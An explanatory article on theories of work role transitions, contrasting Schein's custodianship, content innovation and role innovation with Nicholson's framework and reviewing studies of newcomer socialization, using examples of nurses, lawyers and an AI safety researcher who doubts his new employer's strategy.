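# Content innovation, role innovation and theories of work role transitions

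## What can change when a person takes up a new job?

Content innovation and role innovation are two ways people change the jobs they hold. Content innovators accept a job's purpose but change the methods or knowledge used in it, while role innovators try to change the purpose itself. The terms come from Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who contrasted both with custodianship, in which a newcomer leaves the job's purpose and methods as they are. Theories of work role transitions cover anything that may change when someone moves into a new job, including the person. In the best known of these theories, published in 1984, the British psychologist Nigel Nicholson distinguished four outcomes by how much the newcomer and the job each change.

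Both men built on the idea of a role, which is what other people expect of whoever holds a position: how to behave, which duties to carry out, and for what purpose. *Role Transitions* (2020), an essay in developmental psychology, instead uses "role" for the position itself and "role identity" for the expectations. In the study of work, it is more useful to use "position" for the line on the staffing chart and "role" for everything people expect of the person who fills it.

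Suppose a nurse leaves an intensive care unit for a general ward for older patients, where the position is "staff nurse". The role expectations come from different people, and only some are written in the job description. The ward manager expects complete charts at the end of each shift. Doctors expect a call when a patient gets worse. Colleagues expect the nurse to answer their patients' bells when they are busy, though nobody will mention this until the nurse fails to do it. The purpose of these expectations, which hardly anyone states, is to keep patients safe and on their treatment until they can go home.

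The nurse's move is a work role transition. The term also covers a major change in the content of a job someone already holds, so a nurse who stayed on a ward while the hospital turned it into a stroke unit would go through one too.

Organizational socialization is the process by which the nurse learns the knowledge, norms and values the role requires. Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, set out the framework that most later researchers have used or argued with. They wrote in their 1979 version, quoted in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, that a newcomer acquires "the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role". Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, describe the same process more loosely as the passage from outsider to insider.

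Neither wording makes clear how deep the learning goes. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, includes internalization, in which newcomers take over the norms, values and attitudes around them as a way of making sense of the organization. She dates the start of this learning to the first contact with the organization, often a recruiting interview. Our nurse will learn within a week that the ward's staff dread falls. The nurse may take months to share their dread of falls, and to feel it more strongly than concern about a patient's slow loss of strength in bed, or may never do so. The difference between knowing an organization's values and holding them matters a great deal for anyone who joins with doubts about it.

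### The person or the job, the methods or the purpose

A year after a nurse moves from intensive care to a ward, the nurse's skills and identity may have changed, even if the job is exactly what it was under the previous holder. In intensive care the nurse had one or two patients, each on a monitor. On the ward the nurse has eight, mostly without monitors, and has learned to spot trouble from a patient's colour or an untouched breakfast. The nurse may also have stopped thinking of intensive care as home.

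The job can also change. Suppose a nurse's old unit used a one-page checklist for shift handovers, while the new ward did them from memory. After some weeks, the nurse persuades the ward to adopt the checklist. The work has changed, and the change will probably last after the nurse leaves.

A person can adapt to a job and change it at the same time. The nurse who persuaded the ward to use the checklist may also be the one who learned to read a patient's colour. Factors other than the newcomer's character may matter too. *Mismatches in work role transitions* (1989), by Michael West and a colleague, examined the requirements of the role and the process of socialization, as well as personality, in a study of mismatches between people and their surroundings after a transition. It used questionnaires and diaries to follow 145 student nurses at various stages of training. Nicholson's theory is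 about change in the person and change in the job, and what makes each more likely.

The checklist changed how nurses hand over, but everyone on the ward still judges the work by the same standards: patients should come to no harm, and a handover is better if it drops less information. A nurse might also object to the standards themselves. Keeping frail patients in bed prevents falls, but it also weakens their ability to walk, so some leave the ward unharmed but unable to live at home. If the nurse argues that the job is to send people home able to look after themselves, preventing falls is no longer enough if patients never get out of bed. This new purpose would lead to new methods, such as walks along the corridor or meals at a table.

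Schein's typology sorts newcomers' responses by this distinction between methods and purpose, but it doesn't cover whether the nurse became a different sort of nurse. Nicholson's theory does, but it counts both the checklist and the new purpose as change in the job, without separating them. A full description of a transition therefore needs both, and using one where the other would fit causes much confusion.

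Role orientation is the extent to which a newcomer accepts or redefines the role they are given. People seem to differ in this from the outset. According to *Role Transitions*, some see their roles through a fixed set of social standards, while others rely on their own interpretation of what the position allows. Orientation is easy to confuse with actual change in the role, but either can occur without the other. The nurse could press for a new purpose all year without changing the role, or the ward could start walking its patients because the hospital's management ordered it, even if the nurse was indifferent. Researchers can learn about newcomers' intentions by asking how they see their role, but have to observe the ward to find out whether the role changed.

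How an employer brings people in may affect all of this. In institutionalized socialization, newcomers go through a shared, structured induction. In individualized socialization, the induction is loose and differs from person to person, and the organization, as Bauer and colleagues put it, "largely leaves newcomers to their own devices". A hospital that trains all its new nurses together for a fortnight before they start on a ward is close to the institutionalized approach, while one that gives a new nurse just a uniform and a list of beds is close to the individualized approach.

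Some organizations, however, welcome new ideas from the people they hire. Epstein interviewed 13 supervisors in the main engineering group of a computer firm and found that they deliberately looked for individualistic, creative recruits. A new engineer there who proposed a better method was doing what the role called for. When novelty is itself a role expectation, a newcomer's fresh ideas about methods are weak evidence of whether they accept the purpose of the work.

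### How newcomers' effects became a subject

For a long time researchers looked mainly at what organizations do to newcomers, partly because of where their questions came from. In *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, a talk printed in MIT Sloan Management Review, Schein traced his interest to studies of soldiers and civilians whom the Communists held prisoner during the Korean War. He thought he saw parallels between the indoctrination of those prisoners and what American corporations did with new graduates. So he measured the attitudes and values of students as they left MIT's business school, then followed several groups into their first years of work to see whether those attitudes had changed.

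He then applied the same method to the school itself. On relations between government and business, for instance, the senior executives who came for courses consistently opposed intervention, the faculty favoured it, and the master's students stood roughly in the middle. During their time at the school, the students moved away from the business view and toward the faculty's. This is a sensible way to detect an organization's influence on newcomers, but it looks for change only in the newcomers, so it would not detect changes that recruits had made to a company.

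Employers wanted the same research for practical reasons. They spend heavily on recruitment and lose much of that money when people leave early, so they want to know how to settle new hires in. Bauer and colleagues cite a pre-pandemic estimate that more than a third of new hires leave within the first year.

Schein's own thinking was already changing in the 1960s. By 1964, according to Epstein, he had described three outcomes of socialization. Conformists accept all of an organization's norms and values, and rebels reject all of them. Creative individualists accept only the pivotal ones, which the organization cannot do without, and keep some of their own. This allowed for newcomers who stay and still think independently, but the scale still measured how much of the organization's norms and values a person accepted. *Occupational socialization in the professions* (Schein, 1970) treated role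 innovation as a topic in its own right and drew its examples from professional work. Later in the 1970s, Schein and Van Maanen wrote a theory that linked forms of induction to the responses they tend to produce, including innovative ones.

When West published *Role innovation in the world of work* (1987), three separate social science literatures had taken an interest in role innovation, but there were few field studies. His own study followed job changes among some 1,700 British managers and tested predictions from Nicholson's 1984 theory. West defined role innovation more broadly than Schein did, as any significant new behaviour that someone brings into a role. The nurse's checklist is therefore role innovation under West's definition but content innovation under Schein's, because the purpose of the job didn't change. The label "role innovation in the broad sense" distinguishes West's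 usage from Schein's. The distinction matters because a large study of role innovation in the broad sense may include very few people who tried to change what their job was for.

Research still emphasizes how newcomers adjust to their jobs. Bauer and colleagues reviewed 256 studies and combined 183 of them statistically. They accept that newcomers and their surroundings influence each other, and they include job crafting, in which employees reshape their own tasks, among the things newcomers do. But in their model, the signs of successful adjustment are social acceptance, clarity about the role, mastery of the tasks and a sense of fitting in, and the later outcomes range from job satisfaction to performance and well-being. These all describe the newcomer, so the best-supported findings in the field are about how people settle into jobs and offer only indirect evidence on whether a newcomer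 can change a job.

### A safety researcher who doubts the company

The distinctions become harder to apply, but more useful, when a newcomer's doubts extend beyond the job. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their safety researchers study how these systems could cause serious harm and work to prevent it, for instance by testing a model for dangerous abilities or training it to behave as its developers intend. A newly hired safety researcher might think this work is worth doing but doubt the company's strategy, meaning the goals of the whole organization and its plan for reaching them.

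At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization where he had worked on the risks of advanced AI, to help design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He took the job despite serious concerns, which he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He did not believe that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at a level of risk that a prudent civilization would accept. He wanted governments and companies to hold back its development until they understood much better how to build it safely.

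Readers of Carlsmith's post pressed him on whether the job would change him. Several worried about his company shares, which would lose value if he concluded that Anthropic ought to stop. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep the decision under review. Another commenter passed on the argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something may compromise a person's judgement more than money does. An Anthropic employee thought the shares had almost no effect on his own decisions, but said he did feel other pressures, including his social environment and having a stable, high-status job. These are ordinary forces of socialization, but they are worrying here because a newcomer's doubts may be worth keeping, and losing them would count as a success on the usual measures of adjustment.

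Carlsmith may or may not be able to change his job, but changing it would not settle the larger doubt. A nurse might similarly find nothing wrong with the nursing but think the hospital should never have opened the ward. Better handovers would not answer that objection, and neither would a new purpose for the nurse's role, unless it somehow reached the people who decide which wards the hospital runs. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to public advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He also observed that the company's leadership has an outsized share of the influence over trade-offs between safety and commercial success, whereas he was joining to work on Claude's character.

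## How do custodianship, content innovation and role innovation differ?

Custodians keep a role's purpose and methods as they are, content innovators change the methods, and role innovators try to change the purpose. Before Schein developed these categories, he spent some years classifying newcomers by how many of an organization's norms they accepted. The two schemes don't correspond, and people who treat them as the same tend to misjudge how radical a newcomer is.

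### Norms an organization cannot do without

The older scheme, which Schein set out again in his 1968 talk on the profession of management, sorts newcomers into conformists, rebels and creative individualists. It is based on the idea of pivotal norms, which Epstein calls "absolutely necessary to the organization". An organization may care a lot about its other norms, but it can keep a member who ignores them.

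A commercial law firm could not survive if its lawyers gossiped about clients' affairs, missed court deadlines or refused to charge for their work, so the norms against doing these things are pivotal. The partners also expect young lawyers to stay in the office until the partners leave, wear dark suits and take clients to golf tournaments. A young lawyer who is a conformist follows all of these norms, a creative individualist follows only the pivotal ones, and a rebel rejects them all.

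Schein preferred creative individualism. He considered complete conformity a failure of socialization, like rebellion, because conformity stifles creativity and leads to a sterile bureaucracy.

Epstein turned the scheme into a continuum of innovation, with creative individualism at the innovative end and both conformity and rebellion at the other. Conformists accept things as they are, and rebels, she argued, are "so busy fighting the system" that they cannot create anything. That is plausible for a newcomer who quarrels with everything, but a rebel who wins may change more than any creative individualist. She argued this without comparing what rebels produced with what others did.

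The continuum also doesn't separate content innovation from role innovation, a distinction Schein later thought important. A lawyer who devises a better filing system and a lawyer who persuades the firm to drop its clients and find new ones would both count as innovative. Epstein treats "custodial", Van Maanen and Schein's word, as equivalent to "non-innovative", so every other response falls into a single category.

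The older scheme also has no place for a lawyer who enjoys the suits, the late nights and the golf, but thinks the firm should stop charging its clients. This lawyer accepts the minor norms and rejects a pivotal one. Later textbook writers added the category "subversive rebellion" for such people. The label is unflattering, but in his next work on the subject, Schein described some of the people it would cover much more favorably.

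### Doing the wrong job well

Schein wrote his working paper on role innovation in the professions in 1970 and published it in a journal the following year. At the time, many students and practitioners were making the same complaint about law, medicine, architecture and engineering. These professions kept improving their techniques, but they had become highly specialized, more of their members worked inside large organizations, and hardly anyone took responsibility for problems, such as urban poverty, that no single specialty covered.

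Part of the trouble was deciding who the client was. Schein distinguished immediate, intermediate and ultimate clients. An architect who designs public housing may take instructions from a housing official, who answers to a city council, which ought to act for the families who will live in the flats. The families are the ultimate clients, but the architect may finish the building without meeting any of them. An ingenious architect could please the official by cutting the cost of each flat by a tenth and still build flats that the families hate.

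This architect was clearly creative. The critics objected that professionals innovated in how they worked but rarely in whom they worked for. Schein could not express this by counting the norms a person accepted, so he needed categories that separated the purpose of professional work from the skill it required.

Schein's description of the traditional practitioner fits custodianship. In this type of career, practitioners combine "total acceptance" of their profession's existing norms with "basic acceptance" of its current knowledge and skill. They are content to use their training in "a traditionally defined role". They accept existing licensing procedures and favour strong professional associations run by elected colleagues.

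In this account, custodians work hard to maintain professional norms, so a senior lawyer who trains juniors and sits on a disciplinary committee may be a model custodian. As well as their own habits, custodians defend licensing, which determines who may practise, and the professional associations, which help determine what counts as good practice. They thereby preserve the arrangements through which a profession decides what it is for.

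The gap between "total" and "basic" acceptance also seems deliberate. A doctor who picks up a new procedure at a conference is keeping up with the profession, as any custodian would. To be a content innovator, the doctor would have to add to what doctors in that role know or change what they do. A content innovator might spend years on a better treatment without ever questioning which patients the profession reaches. A role innovator would question that, or ask whether doctors should spend their time keeping people well instead of treating them once they are ill.

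### The definitions of 1979

Van Maanen and Schein extended the typology from the professions to all organizational roles. They divided what a newcomer takes over into three parts. The knowledge base is what someone must know to solve the role's usual problems. The strategic base is the set of ground rules for choosing between solutions. The mission is the role's purpose, which comes partly from the organization's overall mission.

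In a custodial response, the newcomer leaves the role's knowledge, strategy and mission unchanged. In content innovation, the newcomer makes substantive improvements or changes to the knowledge or strategy but keeps the mission. In role innovation, the newcomer rejects the mission as most people in the role understand and justify it, and tries to redefine the ends the role serves.

On this definition, a role innovator has to try to replace the role's purpose but need not succeed. Someone who thinks a role has the wrong purpose but does the work as before is not a role innovator, and neither is someone who neglects the purpose without putting another in its place. Role innovators will often change the methods too, since a new purpose tends to need new methods, but the definition doesn't require it.

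When the categories were extended from professions to organizations, they also came to cover a shorter period. In 1970 Schein was describing whole careers, whereas Van Maanen and Schein were describing how people respond to a particular move. A lawyer could therefore be a custodian in a first job and a role innovator in the next.

### Three ways to be a landlords' lawyer

For a lawyer who joins a firm that acts for landlords, the knowledge base of the role includes housing law and the habits of the local court. The strategic base includes rules such as "file early" and "settle only if the tenant can pay at once". The mission is to recover landlords' property or rent at a reasonable cost.

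A custodian learns the forms, follows the timetable and argues cases much as the last lawyer did, perhaps extremely well.

A content innovator notices that many cases fail because the first notice was filled in wrongly, and sets up software to draft the notices. This lawyer may also find that landlords recover more rent if the firm offers repayment plans early, and persuade the partners to drop the rule requiring immediate payment. Both the knowledge and the strategy have changed, but the landlords still get what they wanted, and more reliably.

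A newcomer who is a role innovator notices that most tenants come to court without a lawyer, decides that the firm's housing lawyers ought to represent them, and tries to bring this about. If this succeeded, the lawyers might still use the same statutes, draft the same kinds of document and argue before the same judges. The drafting software would change more of the working day than the switch to tenants would, but only the switch would change the purpose of the work, so the amount of change is a poor guide to the type of innovation.

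Something like this switch did happen in American law. In 1965 the federal government began to pay for neighbourhood law offices that served people too poor to hire a lawyer. Many lawyers in these offices took cases they hoped would change the law as well as solve one client's problem. This was role innovation compared with the ordinary practice of the profession. But a lawyer who joined an established office in 1968 and worked just as its other lawyers did would have been a custodian there, because that lawyer accepted both the purpose and the methods of the job.

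Both descriptions are right because they concern different roles. One is the role of a lawyer in society, which was Schein's subject in 1970, and the other is a position in a particular office, which Van Maanen and Schein's definitions would cover. People often change the purpose of their work by changing employers, and they may then become custodians of a role that others invented.

### Merton's goals and means

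The sociologist Robert Merton had separated goals from means more than thirty years earlier, in a 1938 essay on why people break social rules. He argued that a society teaches its members what to want and which ways of getting it are acceptable. Americans of every class learned to want wealth, but many had no lawful way to get it. Merton concluded that the structure of a society can push some of its members to break the rules, and that doing so may be a normal response to their situation rather than a defect of character.

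Merton listed five ways people adapt. These can be compared with Schein's typology if we replace society's goals with the purpose of a role.

| Merton's adaptation | Goals | Accepted means | Nearest response in Schein's typology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts | Custodianship |
| Innovation | Accepts | Rejects | Content innovation |
| Ritualism | Gives up | Keeps | None |
| Retreatism | Gives up | Gives up | None |
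| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces | Role innovation, if the methods change too |

Content innovation resembles Merton's innovation less closely than it seems to. Merton's innovators are typically people such as thieves and fraudsters, who want what everyone wants but use forbidden means to get it. Content innovators mostly use new means, which their employers often welcome. But a new method can be unethical and still count as content innovation. A landlords' lawyer who wins more cases by hiding documents from the court has accepted the purpose of the role and changed the method.

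Custodians can be hard to tell apart from ritualists. Merton's ritualists are people like the clerk who has given up hope of getting ahead but still follows every rule. A lawyer may likewise have stopped caring whether landlords get their property back and still file each form on time. A colleague could mistake this lawyer for a custodian, but custodians accept the purpose of the role as well as its procedures. The difference may show only when a procedure stops working. A ritualist will go on filing the old form even after a change in court rules means it no longer gets results, whereas a custodian will complain about it.

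Schein's typology also covers people who keep the means but adopt a new goal, such as the lawyer who uses the same courtroom skills for tenants. Merton's table omits this case. His ritualists keep the means but have no new goal, and his rebels replace both. This is a serious omission for the study of work, because skills take time and effort to learn and people who change their purposes tend to keep their skills.

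### One person's purpose is another's method

The landlords' lawyer recovers property and rent. To the partners, this is a way to keep landlords as clients, and keeping clients is a way to earn an income. Each purpose is a means to the one above it, so the same act can count as content innovation or as role innovation.

Suppose the lawyer proposes that the housing team help landlords to spot tenants in difficulty and agree on a solution before any rent goes unpaid. If this worked, few cases would reach court. The purpose of the housing lawyer's role would have changed from recovering landlords' losses to preventing them. The partners, however, would see it as a new way to keep the same clients. Similarly, the nurse who wants patients to go home able to look after themselves is a role innovator on the ward, but the hospital's director might see this as simply a better way to restore people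 to health.

The distinction between content innovation and role innovation depends on which role is being considered, since almost any new purpose will look like a new method to someone high enough in the organization. The distinction isn't arbitrary, though, because once people agree on the role, a change either alters its purpose or leaves it alone.

The levels also show how far a change would reach. The lawyer who shifts the housing team's focus to prevention has changed the purpose of one role but not the firm's strategy. The partners would still decide whether the firm acts for landlords.

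### A test for telling the types apart

These examples suggest a way to tell the two kinds of innovation apart. A change is content innovation if the role's purpose, as the employer would state it, would stay the same after the change succeeded, and role innovation if it would not. A newcomer who wants to change neither the purpose nor the methods is a custodian.

For the landlords' firm the statement might be: "Our housing lawyers get landlords their property or their rent back at a reasonable cost."

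| Proposed change | Would the statement still be true? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Software that drafts notices | Yes | Content innovation |
| Early repayment plans that let tenants stay | Yes, because landlords get their rent | Content innovation |
| Advice that prevents unpaid rent | No, because lawyers would mostly prevent losses and not recover them | Role innovation |
| Representing tenants against landlords | No, because the work would serve other people | Role innovation |

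The classification depends heavily on how the purpose is worded. If the partners had written "get landlords their property back" and left out the rent, repayment plans would count as role innovation. If they had written "provide excellent legal services", even the switch to tenants would count as content innovation. A useful statement of purpose names who the work is for and what result they should get, but not how the lawyers get it. The statement is best written before looking at the proposed change. Otherwise, someone who favors a radical change can make it seem harmless by choosing a vague purpose, and an opponent can make a small improvement seem radical by choosing a narrow one.

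The statement should also leave out rules of conduct. If the partners added "without misleading the court", the lawyer who hides documents would wrongly count as a role innovator. This lawyer still shares the firm's goals for its clients but has broken a rule about how to pursue them.

Content innovation and role innovation are also hard to tell apart when small changes add up. Suppose a neighbourhood law office exists to help any tenant who faces eviction. A new lawyer shortens the first interview to save time, then introduces a standard form, then sends away people whose cases don't fit the form. The first two steps look like content innovation, and the third might pass for a way of managing the workload. But after a year the office helps only tenants with simple problems, and its statement of purpose is no longer true. The test therefore has to cover the accumulated change as well as each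 step. By definition, role innovation requires an attempt to redefine the purpose, so a lawyer who never meant this to happen is not a role innovator in the full sense, even though the role has a new purpose.

### When the employer wants the change

The test assumes that an employer has one settled view of what a role is for. Revsbæk (2014), in *Adjusting to the Emergent*, studied a global Danish manufacturer in the middle of change, where this was not a safe assumption. Revsbæk examined six cases of people starting work in support functions such as human resources and the legal department, and held 34 interviews with the newcomers, their experienced colleagues and the managers who had hired them.

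The newcomers were guided by the changes the company wanted to make as well as by how it already worked. A newcomer could therefore conform to the company's wishes while breaking with colleagues' habits. Revsbæk concluded that researchers should give up the usual choice between newcomers who assimilate and organizations that accommodate them. Six cases in one changing company cannot show how common this is, but they are enough to raise a problem for any scale that runs from conformity to innovation, because the same act would belong at both ends.

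Schein's later typology works better, provided it is clear who decides the purpose of the role. Suppose the partners decide that the housing team should prevent unpaid rent, and then hire a lawyer to bring this about. The lawyer has accepted the purpose that the partners set, so if anyone is a role innovator it is the partners, even though the team's existing members may see the lawyer as overturning the purpose of their work. If the lawyer had arrived with the same idea and argued for it against the partners' wishes, the lawyer would have been the role innovator.

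A hiring manager and an experienced colleague may describe the same job differently. Revsbæk found that the relationship between the two was an important part of the setting a newcomer entered. The sensible course is to use the job's purpose as stated by whoever has the authority to set it, and to note where colleagues disagree. A newcomer who hears only the colleagues' version could spend months campaigning for a change that the manager already supports.

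### Can a role innovator accept the pivotal norms?

Schein's two schemes seem to conflict over how far a useful innovator can go. In the older scheme, creative individualists accept all the pivotal norms, and Schein admired what they did within those limits. Role innovators reject the purpose of a role, which seems to be what an organization needs most. By the older scheme's standards, they are partway to rebellion. Yet Schein took up role innovation because he thought the professions needed more of it.

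Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the organization from the role. Pivotal norms are those the organization needs, and an organization can often survive a change in the purpose of one of its roles. To serve the hospital's purpose, the nurse on the ward rejects the idea that the job is mainly to keep patients from harm. This makes the nurse both a role innovator and a creative individualist. Van Maanen and Schein's account of a role's mission helps explain how this is possible. A role's mission derives partly from the organization's, so a newcomer can appeal to the organization's mission to challenge the role's.

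The neighbourhood lawyers are a harder case. They kept their clients' secrets and were loyal to them, as the profession required, but they rejected the assumption that lawyers work for people who can pay. Whether that assumption was a pivotal norm depends on what "absolutely necessary" means. If it means whatever the leading members of a profession believe they cannot do without, many lawyers in private practice would have called the norm pivotal. If it means what the profession cannot in fact do without, the norm was not pivotal, because governments could pay some lawyers to serve the poor while the rest went on charging their clients. On this second reading, a role innovator who appears to attack a pivotal norm may show that it was never pivotal.

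Some role innovators reject a pivotal norm on either reading. A lawyer who wants a private firm to work only for tenants who cannot pay is asking it to give up its income, and the firm would close without another source of money. This lawyer is a role innovator in Schein's sense but could not be a creative individualist. The lawyer who hides documents from the court is a content innovator, yet breaks a norm that no law firm can safely do without. A newcomer who would keep the purpose of a job may therefore be more dangerous to an employer than one who wants to replace it.

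## What leads newcomers to question a job's purpose, and has this been measured?

According to the best-known theory, newcomers are most likely to question a job's purpose when they learn it alone and on the job, with no predecessor to copy, among people who value them as they are. Van Maanen and Schein made this prediction in the 1979 essay that defined the three responses. Researchers have since found fairly consistently that loosely structured induction goes with more innovation of some kind. But they mostly counted changes of method and changes of purpose together, so the evidence can't show which practices lead to which kind of change.

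### The combinations predicted in 1979

Van Maanen and Schein described induction as a set of six choices. An employer can train newcomers in a group (collective) or one at a time (individual). It can keep them apart from ordinary staff during training (formal) or let them learn on the job (informal). The stages of a newcomer's progress may follow a known order (sequential) or no clear order (random), and may have a known timetable (fixed) or none (variable). Newcomers may learn from an experienced holder of the role (serial) or have nobody to learn from (disjunctive). The employer may affirm the identity newcomers bring with them (investiture) or try to strip it away (divestiture), as military academies do with new cadets.

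Employers often make these choices without noticing. A firm that hires one lawyer a year has ruled out group training before anyone discusses it.

The essay closes with a combination of practices for each response. A dash means that the combination leaves that choice open.

| Choice | Custodianship | Content innovation | Role innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group or alone | – | Collective | Individual |
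| Apart from the work or on the job | – | Formal | Informal |
| Order of stages | Sequential | Random | Random |
| Timetable | Variable | Fixed | – |
| Predecessor to learn from | Serial | Disjunctive | Disjunctive |
| Newcomer's identity | Divestiture | – | Investiture |

Both kinds of innovation call for newcomers who have no set sequence of steps to follow and no predecessor to imitate. The other four choices distinguish content innovation from role innovation.

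Van Maanen and Schein expected group training to produce custodians or, at best, content innovators, because newcomers who train together settle on a shared view of the job. If a large law firm trains ten new lawyers together for its housing team, they may compare notes and find a much better way to draft notices. But if one of them starts to think the team serves the wrong people, the other nine are likely to disagree. A lawyer who trains alone depends much more on the trainer. This lawyer may question the job's purpose more than any group would if the mentor is sceptical, but may become a very thorough custodian if the mentor is traditional.

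Van Maanen and Schein thought that encouragement to change a role's purpose had to be informal, because it implies disloyalty to the role, the group or even the whole organization. Employers can use formal training to teach new techniques and announce that they want better methods, but few would run a course on why a role has the wrong purpose. For example, a partner who privately thinks the firm should represent tenants might say so to a new lawyer over lunch, but would be unlikely to include it in the induction programme.

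The essay argues that when newcomers don't know when their next promotion is due, the people who decide on promotions have a lot of power over them, and anxious newcomers tend to conform. A lawyer who knows that a review will come after two years can more safely try a new way of drafting in the meantime. It is less clear why the essay specifies a timetable for content innovation but leaves it open for role innovation, since someone with a more radical proposal would seem to need the protection more.

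As for identity, a lawyer who joins a firm after five years at a tenants' charity brings a different idea of whom lawyers should serve. The lawyer is likely to keep that idea, and the confidence to argue for it, if the firm treats this background as an asset, but may lose both if the firm makes every recruit start over. A content innovator needs less of this support because colleagues already share the aim of the work.

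Van Maanen and Schein left these predictions for others to test, and each depends on the whole combination of practices. Elsewhere in the essay, in a passage that Epstein quotes, they wrote that formal induction is "most likely to produce custodial" responses, yet they also include it among the practices they expect to lead to content innovation. Both statements can be true only if formal induction affects people differently when they have no predecessor and no set sequence of stages, which researchers would miss if they examined one practice at a time.

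### A computer firm that hired for creativity

Epstein tested the theory in 1983 by interviewing engineering supervisors at a computer firm. She picked 15 from a list of about 200 to cover a range of ages, education and experience, and spoke to 13 of them for about an hour each. She examined seven practices, including one from a separate article by Van Maanen, which concerned whether one failure ruins a person's prospects (tournament) or everyone can compete afresh each time (contest).

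Epstein attributed the effects of these practices to the anxiety they cause. Newcomers who know exactly what to do feel little anxiety and have no reason to try anything else. Very anxious newcomers either conform or rebel. Moderately anxious newcomers are uncertain enough to experiment and secure enough to take a risk. Epstein adapted this idea from Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews's research on scientists and engineers. An innovative firm should therefore induct people in ways that leave them moderately anxious.

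Twelve of the 13 supervisors described an unstructured workplace in which newcomers had to find their own way. Most said that people learned about career options "by osmosis". One described a newcomer who arrived on his first day to find that the man who had hired him was no longer there. Six of the seven practices matched what Epstein expected of an innovative firm. She had also predicted a fixed timetable, but the firm had none, which she attributed to growth of more than 20% a year. Careers moved fast and the uncertainty affected everyone, so people had little reason to worry about falling behind.

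The six confirmed links out of seven are limited evidence, because Epstein asked supervisors how they brought people in but never measured what the newcomers went on to change. She inferred the outcome from an internal document's description of the firm's climate as innovative, an earlier outside study's description of the firm as a leader in its technical field, and the industry's reputation for rapid change. The six results also overlap, since she used the same remarks about learning by osmosis to classify the firm's induction as informal, variable, random and disjunctive.

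Two of the predictions also did not point only to innovation. The theory expects informal and individual induction to encourage innovation where the trainers are innovative and conformity where they are not, so a conservative firm could have used the same practices. Hiring is another possible explanation, since recruits chosen for their creativity might have innovated after almost any induction.

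Epstein treated innovation as one thing, so her study cannot separate content innovation from role innovation. But her findings can be compared with the combinations of 1979. The firm used all five practices that should lead to role innovation and only two of the five that should lead to content innovation. Taken literally, the theory predicts that the firm's new engineers would try to redefine what engineering was for.

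In the interviews, three supervisors said that what mattered was the work that got done, not how or when people did it. This suggests that engineers had freedom over their methods, which is what a content innovator needs, but it doesn't imply that they could decide what the work should achieve. Either the theory is wrong about which practices produce content innovation, or the engineers were challenging the purpose of their jobs in ways nobody asked about.

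### Five statements about changing a job

In a study published in 1986, the management researcher Gareth Jones surveyed 102 MBA graduates before they started work and again about five months afterwards. He wrote 30 statements about induction, such as "This organization puts all newcomers through the same set of learning experiences". QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a guide from an American centre that studies the child welfare workforce, describes this questionnaire as the most common way to assess induction practices.

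Graduates who reported a structured, shared induction tended to keep their roles as they were (custodianship), while those who reported a looser one tended to innovate. The link between structured induction and custodianship was stronger among graduates who had less confidence in their own abilities.

Jones asked the graduates how far they agreed with five statements about how they treated their roles. The first was that they had tried to redefine their role and change what it required of them. A lawyer who gets out of writing a weekly report could agree with this, and so could one who wants to serve different clients.

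The second item describes someone who is satisfied with the job's overall responsibilities but has changed its procedures, which is close to a definition of content innovation. Only the third is about whether the newcomer has changed the "mission or purpose" of the role. The fourth is a statement that the procedures are generally appropriate. Jones scored it in reverse, so disagreement counts as innovative, but someone who thinks the procedures are poor may have done nothing about them. The fifth combines trying to change procedures with trying to introduce new work goals, so someone who has tried only one cannot answer accurately.

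Jones combined the answers into a single score. Suppose two lawyers at the landlords' firm fill in the questionnaire, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first still works for landlords but has brought in software that drafts notices. The second has persuaded the partners to let the housing team represent tenants, using much the same documents in the same courts. Their answers are invented but plausible for each lawyer.

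| Statement, in brief | Points for the content innovator | Points for the role innovator |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to redefine the role and its requirements | 3 | 7 |
| Satisfied with responsibilities, but altered procedures | 7 | 1 |
| Changed the mission or purpose | 1 | 7 |
| Procedures are appropriate (reversed) | 7, for an answer of 1 | 3, for an answer of 5 |
| Tried to change procedures and bring in new goals | 4 | 4 |
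| **Total** | **22** | **22** |

Both lawyers score 22 out of 35. A custodian who has changed nothing and thinks the procedures are fine could score 5, so the scale can separate people who leave a job alone from people who do not, as Jones wanted. But someone who strongly denies having changed the job's purpose can still score as high as 29. The second statement also gives more points to people who are satisfied with the job's responsibilities, so a role innovator loses points for the dissatisfaction that prompted the attempt to innovate.

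A researcher who still had the original answers could look at the third statement alone, which would help, but a single statement is an unreliable measure. Some newcomers would agree with it because they had set themselves a higher sales target, and others would disagree because they had tried to change the job's purpose and failed. Role innovators may also be rare. If one graduate in twenty were a role innovator, a sample of 102 would contain about five, too few to link role innovation with any particular kind of induction.

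### Why Jones reversed two predictions

Jones arranged the six choices along a single scale. He put collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investiture practices at the institutionalized end, and their opposites at the individualized end. He expected the first set to produce custodians and the second to produce innovators. Van Maanen and Schein, by contrast, had expected a fixed timetable and investiture to favour innovation.

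Jones reasoned that newcomers who know when each stage of their career will come face less uncertainty, which would incline them to accept the job as they found it. Without a timetable, they have to work out for themselves how to do the job. He understood investiture largely as support from established colleagues. Newcomers who get a warm welcome have good reason to adopt their colleagues' view of the work, while those who get a cold one must rely more on their own.

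The two sides disagree about how uncertainty affects newcomers. Van Maanen and Schein thought that a newcomer with no timetable would become anxious and avoid risks, whereas Jones thought that a newcomer without ready answers would invent some. Epstein's idea of moderate anxiety is compatible with both views, which makes it hard to refute. Unless a researcher measures the anxiety first, any innovative newcomer can be called moderately anxious, and any conformist too anxious or not anxious enough.

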